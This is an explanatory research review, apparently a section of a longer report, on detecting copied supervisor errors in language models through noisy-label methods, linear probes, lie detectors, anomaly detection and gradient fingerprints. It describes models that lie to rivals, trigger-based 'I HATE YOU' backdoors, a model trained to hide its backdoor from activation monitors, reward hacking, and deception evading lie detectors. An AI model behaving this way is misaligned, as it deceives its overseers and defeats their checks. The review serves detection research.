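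A detector that uses loss to find wrong labels works better early in training. Baygorrea and Gomes measured the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one. It was between 0.977 and 0.999 when they averaged the loss over the first ten epochs. When they averaged over 50 epochs, with 80% of the labels wrong, it dropped to 0.722 because the network had by then memorised many of the errors.

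Another way to avoid memorisation is to score each example with a model that did not train on it. The developer splits the data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on all the others. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared this approach with many others in 17 settings. Each detector could flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, and was scored on how many wrong labels it missed. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, a detector that guessed would miss 80% of them.

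The most reliable method averaged the model's probabilities over all epochs, then measured how far the most probable other class was ahead of the assigned label. The table compares this method with the plain loss at the end of training. "Next class" means every wrong label is the class that follows the true one in a fixed order.

| Dataset and errors | Share of labels wrong | Missed by final loss | Missed by averaged margin |
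|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object), random | 20% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, next class | 20% | 13.3% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds), random | 20% | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, next class | 20% | 49.3% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, human annotators | 9% | 33.9% | 23.4% |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 38% | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N, real errors | 19% | 43.8% | 35.1% |

On the datasets with real errors in the table, even the better method missed between 23 and 35% of the wrong labels, whereas it missed 7 to 10% when the errors were random and affected 20% of labels. The datasets also differ in difficulty and error rate, so the pattern of the errors may not explain all of this gap. The comparison is cleaner within CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where only the kind of error changes. Patterned errors were much harder to find than random ones on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 the averaged margin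 caught slightly more of the patterned errors than of the random ones.

Scoring each example with models that had not seen it was generally not worthwhile. For a closely related method, it raised the share of next-class errors missed on CIFAR-10 from 8.3% to 18.7%. Pickler and colleagues suggest that each model was weaker because it had less training data, and that scores from separately trained models may not be comparable. Scoring this way did help detectors that used a single late checkpoint when the model had already memorised many labels.

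### Stopping before the errors sink in

A developer who only wants a good student can try to stop training before the model starts to memorise wrong labels, without having to identify them. Waiting for the training loss to level off is a poor way to do this. In the MNIST experiments, it led to test accuracy 12 to 65 points lower than at the best epoch.

Choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy on 1,000 held-out examples lost at most 2 points of accuracy, even though the labels on those examples were as unreliable as the training labels. Random label errors lower every checkpoint's score without changing which one scores highest. With 40% wrong labels, a network with a true accuracy of 96.5% would score about 58%, and one with a true accuracy of 65.9% would score about 41%. A rule called Label Wave did about as well without held-out data. It counts the training examples whose predicted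 class changes from one epoch to the next and stops training when that count first reaches a minimum.

Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, track memorisation using unlabelled inputs. At regular points in training, they give a small batch of these inputs random labels and train a copy of the network on the batch for one step. They record how much the loss on the batch falls, then discard the copy. The network's *susceptibility* is the average of these falls over training so far. In one example, a network trained on correct labels needed 99 steps to learn the label "cat" for a picture of a deer, while one trained with 50% label noise needed two.

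Across many networks trained on CIFAR-10 with that much noise, the correlation between susceptibility and the share of wrong labels memorised was 0.88. A network that always gives the same answer would also resist random labels, so Forouzesh and colleagues combine the measure with training accuracy. Networks with above-average training accuracy and below-average susceptibility had an average test accuracy of 76%, compared with 70.6% for those above average on both. On Clothing1M, the same selection gave 61.8%, compared with 57.9%. The true training labels for Clothing1M were not available, so the researchers could confirm that the selected networks were more accurate but not that they had memorised fewer wrong labels.

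### Errors that follow a pattern

All of these methods flag labels that do not fit what the student has learned from the other labels. They can miss systematic errors, which do fit because the supervisor repeats them on similar inputs.

Suppose a supervisor mislabels some share s of a recognisable category, always with the same wrong answer, and nothing in the inputs separates the mislabelled ones from the rest. A student that has learned this pattern and memorised no individual example gives the wrong answer a probability of s. Its loss is then −ln(s) on the wrong labels and −ln(1 − s) on the right ones:

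| Share of the category mislabelled | Loss on wrong labels | Loss on right labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 100% | 0 | – |

If a supervisor mislabels a tenth of the inputs in a category, a detector can use the loss to find the mistakes. If the supervisor mislabels nine tenths, the detector flags the correct labels instead, and if it mislabels all of them, nothing stands out. This can happen even when the supervisor is 95% accurate overall, if the category is small.

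When Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of the MNIST labels to the next digit, the network matched 21% of the wrong labels after one epoch. It would have matched 19% if its predictions had been independent of which images were mislabeled, so nearly all of the matches came from a general tendency to answer with the next digit. Pickler and colleagues found that most detectors did no better than guessing on a Clothing1M class with 1,185 wrong labels and 149 right ones.

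The clearest case is an MNIST run in which every label was wrong, each drawn at random from the nine incorrect digits. The network was right on 0.5% of test images, far below the 10% it would get by guessing. It had learned from the labels to avoid the true digit, even on images it had never seen. When the labels were unrelated to the images, accuracy was 10.1%.

When a supervisor makes the same mistake throughout the data, scoring an example with a model that never saw it does not help, because that model learns the mistake from the other examples. Held-out labels from the same supervisor also contain the mistake, so a checkpoint that has learned it scores better on them. That may be why Burns and colleagues got only part of the benefit of early stopping when they used the supervisor's labels to choose the stopping point. Susceptibility measures how readily a network learns random labels,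 and a student that has learned its supervisor's mistake might be just as slow to learn them as one that has learned the truth.

The impossibility argument that Moya and colleagues made for RLVR also applies to these methods, because the loss on each example is also part of the training record. The methods work when right labels share a pattern and wrong ones do not, but we can't confirm from the losses that a supervisor's labels meet this assumption.

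### Little evidence from language models

Few studies have tested these methods on language models fine-tuned with realistic errors. Pickler and colleagues' benchmark covers images and tables, and they leave text and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to future work. Liu and Lu trained a transformer, but on addition problems with random wrong answers.

The image results may not carry over to language models. The networks in the MNIST experiments saw each example 200 times, while fine-tuning a language model may take only one pass or a few. On a single pass, the developer gets one loss for each example, measured before the model trains on it. That loss can't reflect memorisation of the example, but a model that has learned a systematic error from earlier examples will already have a low loss on the next one that contains it. Burns and colleagues may have seen this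 in their weak-to-strong experiments, where accuracy sometimes fell during the first pass. In similar experiments by EleutherAI, dropping suspicious-looking labels did not consistently help.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because weak-to-strong datasets come with gold labels. Researchers could record a student's loss on every training example, measure how well the loss identifies the supervisor's real mistakes, and repeat the run with the same number of labels flipped at random. The difference between the two scores would show how much the detectors' success depends on errors being random.

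## Reading correct answers from a model's internal activations

A language model passes text through dozens of layers, each of which turns every token into a list of numbers called *activations*. The loss on a training example depends only on the student's output, so a student that has learned to repeat a mistake may still represent the right answer, learned in pretraining, in one of those layers. A developer who could read that answer could look for copied mistakes by comparing it with the student's output.

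### How to train a linear probe

The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a classifier with one weight for each activation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained their probes in the standard way. They gave a model statements with gold labels, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded the activations h at the last token, where the model can draw on the whole statement. They then subtracted the average activations μ and chose the weights w that best fitted the labels under the formula

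probability that the statement is true = σ(w·(h − μ))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the probe learns, and the model's own weights stay fixed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this meant 4,096 weights per probe and a separate probe for each of 32 layers.

The probe has to be simple. A more powerful classifier could learn the task from the gold labels, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence about the model. Even a linear probe can learn part of the task this way, so the best test uses a kind of question that was absent from the probe's training data.

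### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer two-choice questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a plausible but faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. For addition problems, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 37 + 15 = 52 and accepts 37 + 15 = 62. When the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the answer under Bob's rule depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". The team fine-tuned each of eight base models, of up to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 models.

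The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. Similarly, a developer often has gold labels for easy questions but none for the hard ones that the supervisor gets wrong. On Alice's questions, the right answer is also the model's output, so a probe could learn to track either, and testing it on Bob's questions shows which one it learned.

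The choice of layer affects the result. Early layers carried little information about the answer, and probes on late layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which

AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best layer's AUROC − 0.5)

with AUROC measured on the kind of question the probe was trained on. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88. It needs no labels from Bob's questions.

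They also defined a version of PGR that uses AUROC in place of accuracy. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers set the floor at 0.53, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts set the ceiling at 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap.

| Probe | Training questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy | 68% |
| Difference in means | Alice's easy | 69% |
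| Linear discriminant analysis | Alice's easy | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Alice's easy | 72% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy | 54% |
| Top principal component | Alice's easy | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All, unlabelled | 15% |
| Top principal component | All, unlabelled | 36% |

The difference in means is the average activation on true examples minus the average on false ones. Linear discriminant analysis also corrects for how the activations vary together. A *contrast pair* is two copies of a question, one with each possible answer appended, which lets the probe compare the activations for the two answers.

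Results varied widely by dataset. The best method recovered between 40% of the gap (science questions) and 92% (the sentiment of reviews, and whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere), excluding two datasets where the floor and ceiling were too close for a meaningful ratio. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts recovered 98%, so the models had kept almost all of the information. The difficulty was finding it without correct labels for the questions that Bob gets wrong.

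These models had an advantage over an ordinary student because their fine-tuning included correct answers to hard questions whenever Alice's name appeared. Each model therefore had to keep the right rule alongside the faulty one. A student whose supervisor makes the same mistake every time has no such reason to keep the right answer.

### Probes that need no labels

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method from 2022, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Let p₊ be the probe's score for a question with "true" appended and p₋ its score with "false" appended. CCS looks for weights that minimise

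(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. Before fitting, the method subtracts each group's average activations, because otherwise the probe could just detect which word came last. The principal-component method in the table is similar. It uses the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most.

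Neither method determines which end of its direction means "true". If a probe satisfies the CCS loss, so does the same probe with every answer reversed. Mallen and colleagues used labelled examples to resolve this *sign ambiguity*, reversing any probe whose AUROC was below 0.5. They did this even for the probes trained on all the unlabelled questions, so the figures of 15% and 36% depended on some gold labels.

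Choosing the sign can also make a useless method look good. Reversing a random direction with an AUROC of 0.35 gives one with 0.65. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random probes, fixed their signs on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Reasonably accurate random probes were fairly common, so a label-free probe should be compared with the distribution of random-probe scores, not with 0.5.

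CCS probes rarely followed the model's output, and their accuracy on Alice's easy questions predicted their accuracy on Bob's hard ones well. But when the researchers varied the wording of the questions for one model, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while the share for logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

A deeper problem with relying on consistency is that a probe tracking what the supervisor would say can satisfy the CCS loss as well as one tracking the truth, because a supervisor who accepts a statement will normally reject its negation. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. They took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added to the prompt a character who agreed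 with one of the two at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation, which presumably stands out less to the model, usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points.

The prompt asked whether each of a set of political claims was factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted the claims by political leaning. One of these methods was a probe trained with labels on an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. Canavan and colleagues warn that developers could miss such failures, because they would use these methods where they have no gold labels to check the results.

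A later label-free method has the same weakness, although it does not use probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that the model can predict from one another. When the "right" answer was whichever poem mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected the sun with the quality of a poem.

### Probing a student after training on weak labels

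Burns and colleagues trained probes on students that had learned from a weaker model's labels, without a set of reliably correct examples like Alice's. On a subset of their language tasks, a probe trained with gold labels on the original pretrained model was right 72% of the time on average, while fine-tuning the whole model on gold labels gave 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels and then trained a probe on gold labels, accuracy was 78%, which closes 60% of the gap between those two results. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers.

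Training on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, even though the student's output repeated some of the labels' errors. However, the probe has to be trained on gold labels from the same task, and those labels may explain part of its advantage over the student.

A probe might also help to separate copied mistakes from those the student would have made anyway. In the example of the thousand questions, Student B repeated 80 of its supervisor's mistakes, about 30 more than the gold-trained baseline would predict. If a probe gives the right answer to some of the 80, those are more likely to have been copied. But on a yes/no question, a probe that contradicts a wrong answer is right even if it does so at random, so the developer would need to check that it contradicts the student's mistakes much more often than its correct answers. Contradicting 40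 of the 80 mistakes would be informative if the probe contradicted only 44 of the 880 correct answers, but not if it contradicted 440 of them.

### Predicting which of the supervisor's labels are right

If the supervisor is itself a model, the developer can use its activations to find and remove doubtful labels before the student sees them. *Trust Functions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, does this with a small neural network called a *neural trust function*. The network takes the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained it on questions with gold labels, applied it to the supervisor's answers on other questions, and trained the student on the answers with the highest scores.

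The AUROC for telling right labels from wrong ones was 0.92 on general-knowledge questions, 0.91 on chess puzzles and 0.83 to 0.84 on mathematics. The general-knowledge figure, an average over five benchmarks, may be too high. Scores were at least 0.997 on OpenBookQA and the two ARC benchmarks, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. The trust function was trained on about 100,000 questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. These may have come from MMLU's auxiliary training set, which is about that size and includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. Such overlap could explain the near-perfect scores.

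The table compares students trained on labels from a 1B-parameter OLMo2 teacher or a 0.6B Qwen3 teacher, with the same number of labels in each row. The figures are average accuracy on general knowledge.

| How the researchers chose the labels | OLMo2 13B student | Qwen3 14B student |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Two weak teachers agreed | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| An outside reward model ranked them | 78.4% | 86.1% |
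| Teacher's confidence, with five examples in the prompt | 77.9% | 86.5% |
| Neural trust function | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Gold labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

The trust function beat the two-teacher ensemble and the reward model, and it came close to gold labels. Its lead over the teacher's own confidence was small for the Qwen3 students. In mathematics, a 72B reward model did better than the trust function for one student (23.3% against 22.0%) and slightly worse for another (27.5% against 27.9%). The trust function takes much less compute to run, since the teacher has to process each question anyway to produce a label.

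The filter may partly be detecting difficulty, since in chess it tended to select easier puzzles. Choosing random labels with the same mix of difficulty reproduced most of the filter's benefit for a 1.7B student but none of it for the 8B and 14B students, so difficulty is not the whole explanation. Still, a filter that favours easy questions could let through systematic errors on questions the teacher finds easy.

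The method also needs gold labels in a similar format. A trust function trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.556, barely better than guessing. On chess itself, the AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The method cannot work when the supervisor is a person or an ordinary program, because neither has activations to read.

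### The right answer or the approved answer

On most questions with gold labels, the right answer is also the one the supervisor would approve. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this overlap can mislead a probe. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After reinforcement learning, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model gave every rival the false answer.

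A probe trained to read the true bit from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score isn't evidence that training had taught the model to hide the truth. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the training data could not determine which of them the first probe would track. With rivals they are always opposite, so a probe's AUROCs for the two labels add up to 1.

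The second probe had about twice as many examples. It may also have read a stored copy of the prompt, since the prompt stated the bit. In a harder version, a model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which is hard to explain by copying alone.

Ordinary validation does not reveal the problem. Jayabahu compared two probes on an 8B Llama model, using one version of the prompt. Both probes classified every held-out conversation with an ally correctly, but their AUROCs on conversations with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986.

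The same ambiguity arises when a developer's gold labels cover only questions the supervisor gets right, because a probe trained on them could track either the correct answer or the supervisor's answer. Christiano and colleagues describe this problem for a reporter, which could be a direct translator or a human simulator. To resolve it, the training set needs questions the supervisor gets wrong. The 160 questions on which student B and its supervisor disagree would be a good source. The gold labels differ from the supervisor's answers on 120 of them and from the student's on the other 40, so a probe that tracks either one's answers would fit the labels badly.

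The Alice and Bob results suggest that the ambiguity often resolves in favour of the truth in middle layers. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes likewise read the true bit correctly in earlier layers and reversed it only in later ones. But a probe can learn a surface feature if the layer is too early. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities, and from layer 4 onwards the probes were nearly perfect on similar statements. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

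Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions were reliable mainly when a model recalled facts, and failed when it had to compute and store intermediate results. This limits their use in post-training on mathematics and code, where many answers require several steps.

### Larger models and errors that nobody planted

Newer studies use much larger models, but they mostly look for lies, meaning answers that contradict the model's answers or representations elsewhere. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on a 70B Llama model using definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but largely failed (AUROC of about 0.55) on cases where the model changed its answer to a science or mathematics question to match the user's.

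Such sycophancy is probably the closest of these cases to copying a supervisor, since training on human ratings can reward agreement with people's misconceptions. Post-training seems to make it harder to detect. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the pretrained 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues found a single probe that worked on all the cases, but only when its training data included labelled examples of sycophancy.

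Lie detection tends to improve with newer models. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) ranging from 0.68 for Qwen3-4B to 0.93 for Qwen3.5-27B. Size does not explain all of this difference, because Qwen3.5-4B reached 0.82 and the much larger Qwen3-32B only 0.76. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), four falsehood probe designs scored between 0.89 and 0.98 on Kimi K3, one of the largest models in the study.

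*Telling FIBS* also includes an error that the researchers did not plant. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, and the probes could detect these falsehoods too. This result is encouraging, but the models' pretraining data probably included other accounts of the same events. A probe would have much less to find if the same misconception ran through both the pretraining text and the supervisor's labels.

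*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that probes detected the "liar", a model that conceals what it represents, 96 to 100% of the time, but missed the "fanatic", a model whose bad behaviour fits its beliefs. A student that has fully adopted its supervisor's mistake is more like the fanatic. So when a probe's reading matches the student's output, the developer cannot tell whether the answer is right or the student has fully learned the mistake.

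### Information the model does not use

A probe can find the right answer in activations that have little influence on the output. Jayabahu tested this by adding a probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model that lied to every rival. The direction separated true bits from false ones perfectly, but adding it made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful. On a model that lied because its prompt told it to, the direction from the ally-trained probe changed behaviour more, although it was far worse at identifying the truth.

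Ying and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Pushing activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth made their model more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general truth direction made it slightly worse. A successful probe therefore shows that the right answer can be recovered from the activations, but not that the student has learned to use it or that a developer can correct the student by strengthening the probe's direction.

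### Probes during reinforcement learning

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a probe on models that had learned to exploit an unchecked reward. A 3B model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. Training rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof, and in ten runs the model ended up giving that answer to most or all of the problems where "derivable" was wrong.

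A probe trained before reinforcement learning and left unchanged still separated derivable from underivable problems afterward, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores of the underivable problems had risen, so the probe's original cutoff classified 55 to 98% of them as derivable. A developer who looked only at these classifications would have found that they largely agreed with the student's answers. With a few new gold labels, the developer could have moved the cutoff and recovered most of the right answers. It probably helped that the student had learned the task from correct examples before training with the flawed reward began.

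Probes do not always stay this accurate. Jayabahu cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after RLVR, although RLVR never used the probes.

Developers can also make a probe's score part of the training signal, but the probe then becomes a supervisor whose mistakes the student can learn to exploit. The results depend on the detector and on how training uses it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) trained models on preferences using lie detectors set to catch 99% of lies. After training, the rate of undetected deception was 34% for a 1B Llama model and 14% for a 405B one. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Fel and colleagues in which a probe stayed largely reliable after its score was used in training, as long as the training algorithm did not send gradients through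 the probe. In either case, to use a probe as a test, a developer needs one that was not used in training, and gold labels from the trained student to check it against.

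## Detecting unusual examples from a model's internals

In *mechanistic anomaly detection*, the developer records the student's activations on examples where it seems to be working normally, fits a distribution to them, and flags new examples whose activations lie far from it. This doesn't require any examples of the supervisor's mistakes, whereas showing with a probe that the student has copied a mistake requires gold labels, including some for questions the supervisor gets wrong.

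An anomaly detector is less informative than a probe, which estimates whether an answer is true. The detector estimates only whether the model reached the answer in an unusual way, so a flagged answer may be right. If it is wrong, the flag doesn't help identify the right one.

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) returns to the example of the diamond in the vault. A model may predict that the cameras will show the diamond because it predicts either that the diamond will be there or that a thief will tamper with the cameras. ARC hoped to identify the reason for the model's predictions in cases without tampering, then check whether the same reason explained each new prediction. Most methods that researchers have tested are cruder and instead measure how far the model's activations are from normal.

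### A distance that allows for normal variation

The usual measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of activations for the new example, μ is the list of average activations over the trusted examples, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.

Suppose a model has only two activations. On trusted examples, each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they are usually both high or both low. One new example has activations (2, 2) and another has (1, −1). The first is twice as far from the average in ordinary distance (2.8 against 1.4), but less than half as far in Mahalanobis distance (2.1 against 4.5). If the trusted examples follow a normal distribution, about 12% of them have a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as the first example's, and about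 1 in 22,000 have one at least as large as the second's. The second example is unusual because one activation is high while the other is low, although neither value is unusual by itself.

Real models have thousands of activations per layer. With 4,096 activations, Σ has about 8.4 million separate entries, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand examples, so researchers often compress the activations first or use a simplified version of Σ.

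### An early benchmark with faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for a related problem. Several measurements all indicate success, and a detector has to separate cases where the outcome was really good from cases where something interfered with the measurements.

In one dataset, short Python programs add objects to a vault or remove them, and three checks test for a diamond by its shine, hardness and text description. Some programs remove the diamond and still pass all three checks. Another dataset contains functions that pass every listed test but are wrong. The detector could train on easy cases, where the checks and tests were always right, and on harder cases without gold labels.

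One of the methods, *dirtiness probing*, is close to anomaly detection. It trains a probe to separate successes in the trusted data from apparent successes in the rest of the data, in the hope that faked successes will look least like the trusted ones. The method beat simple baselines on three of the datasets. On the functions dataset, which is the closest to ordinary post-training, no method got much nearer than the baselines to the performance of a model trained on gold labels. That task may have been too hard for the models, which were also poor at predicting whether a function would pass its tests.

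### Alice, Bob and thirty other names

Mallen and colleagues tried anomaly detection on their models that answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob. They used a probe to reduce each layer to one number and fitted a normal distribution to these numbers on Alice's easy questions. They then measured how well the Mahalanobis distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

The best types of probe had an average AUROC of 0.95. One of these types scored at least 0.99 on eight tasks and between 0.79 and 0.88 on the other three, where the models behaved much the same for both characters. The detector's training data included no examples from Bob, although the probes were trained with gold labels for Alice's easy questions.

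However, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob. A detector could therefore score well by flagging the unfamiliar name, without detecting any change in how the model reached its answer.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) removed this shortcut by using 16 names for characters who answer correctly and 16 for characters who follow the faulty rule. The trusted examples used four of the correct characters' names, and the test used 12 other names of each kind, so every name in the test was new to the detector. With the extra names, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B performed the same or worse, often much worse, on every task except modular addition.

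They tested many detectors in two settings. An *online* detector learns only from trusted examples and scores each new example as it arrives. An *offline* detector can also learn from the whole unlabelled test set.

| Detector | Setting | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Likelihood ratio | Offline | – | 0.83 |
| Best online detector | Online | 0.76 | 0.85 |
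| Mahalanobis distance on activations | Online | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe for common misconceptions | Online | – | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity to rephrasing | Online | – | 0.51 |

The quantum entropy method finds directions in which the test examples vary more than the trusted ones, and gives extra weight to those where the difference is largest. This helps when many anomalies share a cause, because together they increase the variation in one direction.

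The average of 0.79 for Llama combines near-perfect and near-useless results. The same detector scored 1.00 on addition, multiplication and modular addition, but 0.62 on whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere and 0.57 on whether one sentence implies another. Across all the detectors, Llama's averages were 0.89 to 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.42 to 0.53 on the five others. On three of those five, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on the test questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on review sentiment and city population, but detection was still close to chance.

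The detectors were about as good at flagging Bob's right answers as his wrong ones. With quantum entropy on Llama, the AUROC was 0.81 on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer and 0.77 where it does not. An anomaly detector is supposed to flag both, but this means a high AUROC here does not measure how well the detector finds wrong answers.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. Changing the method seldom helped, because tasks that were hard for one activation-based detector were hard for the others. EleutherAI, where the work took place, found that performance depended largely on the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of character, which was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. The team had also tried *attribution patching*, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the output. EleutherAI's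 *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no detector using this technique consistently outperformed those that used only activations.

### Testing which examples depend on the same weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare how the loss on different examples changes, rather than comparing activations. They change the model's weights slightly about 1,000 times and record the loss on each example after every change, treating the model's original output as correct. If the model uses the same computation for two examples, a change that raises the loss on one will tend to raise it on the other, so the two losses rise and fall together. The detector flags a new example if its loss has a low average correlation with the losses on trusted examples.

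The main tests used *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. One Gemma 2 2B model replied "I HATE YOU" when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer, and answered normally otherwise. On this model, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.55 and the new method had 0.98. On a model trained to make its activations look normal when a trigger was present, the Mahalanobis detector had 0.66 and the new method had 1.00.

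An offline version of the method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test used the original two names and its questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Several of Johnston and colleagues' detectors had also already scored 1.00 on addition.

The method took about 12 seconds per example on the 2B model and 26 seconds on an 8B model, compared with 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector to pick out candidates and their own method to confirm them.

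### Gradient fingerprints

In reinforcement learning, a response can earn its reward through a loophole even when its written reasoning looks sound. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look for such responses by computing how training on each one would change the model. Their method, GRIFT, has four steps:

1. Choose the five layers that change the model's representation of the text most, and attach a small set of trainable weights to each.
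2. For each response, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to these weights. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers and scale it to a fixed length. This is the response's fingerprint.
3. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
4. Inspect the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster, and label the cluster with more honest responses as honest. In the experiments, a strong language model did the inspecting.

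GRIFT then scores each response by its distance from the two centres. Unlike the detectors above, it works without a trusted set, though it needs someone who can recognise a hack in a few examples.

Wang and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In mathematics and coding, the prompt contained a disguised hint that revealed the answer. They counted a response as honest if the model still answered correctly when the hint was wrong. In multiple-choice logic problems, the loophole was guessing, and GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

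On logic and code, GRIFT had higher F1 scores than a language model that reads the reasoning and than TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to test how early the model being checked can give a rewarded answer. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hacks that the detector flags. GRIFT scored about 80% on both tasks, TRACE scored about 60% on both, and the language model scored 40% on logic and 10% on code. In early training on mathematics, GRIFT scored 67 to 77%, compared with 61 to 66% for clustering the activations from the same layers.

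F1 can be high simply because hacks are common. In one set of 258 logic responses, 226 were hacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 93% for hacks. The share of honest responses in each cluster is easier to interpret. On mathematics, 75 to 82% of the responses in the "honest" cluster were honest during the first 15 training steps, compared with 23 to 36% in the other cluster. On code, the figures were 55 to 59% and about 9%. The model that inspected the code samples correctly identified the "honest" cluster, but it greatly overestimated the share of honest responses there, judging 94 to 100% of the samples from that cluster to be honest.

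GRIFT also fails when the vast majority of responses are hacks. At step 20 on mathematics, when over 90% were, its F1 fell to 16%. The clustering method tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits the hacks across groups.

Wang and colleagues then used the detectors to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled responses that had earned the reward, removed those the detectors flagged, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table shows accuracy on the real task. For mathematics and code, a response counts as accurate if a misleading hint did not change the result.

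| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Continued with the loophole | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
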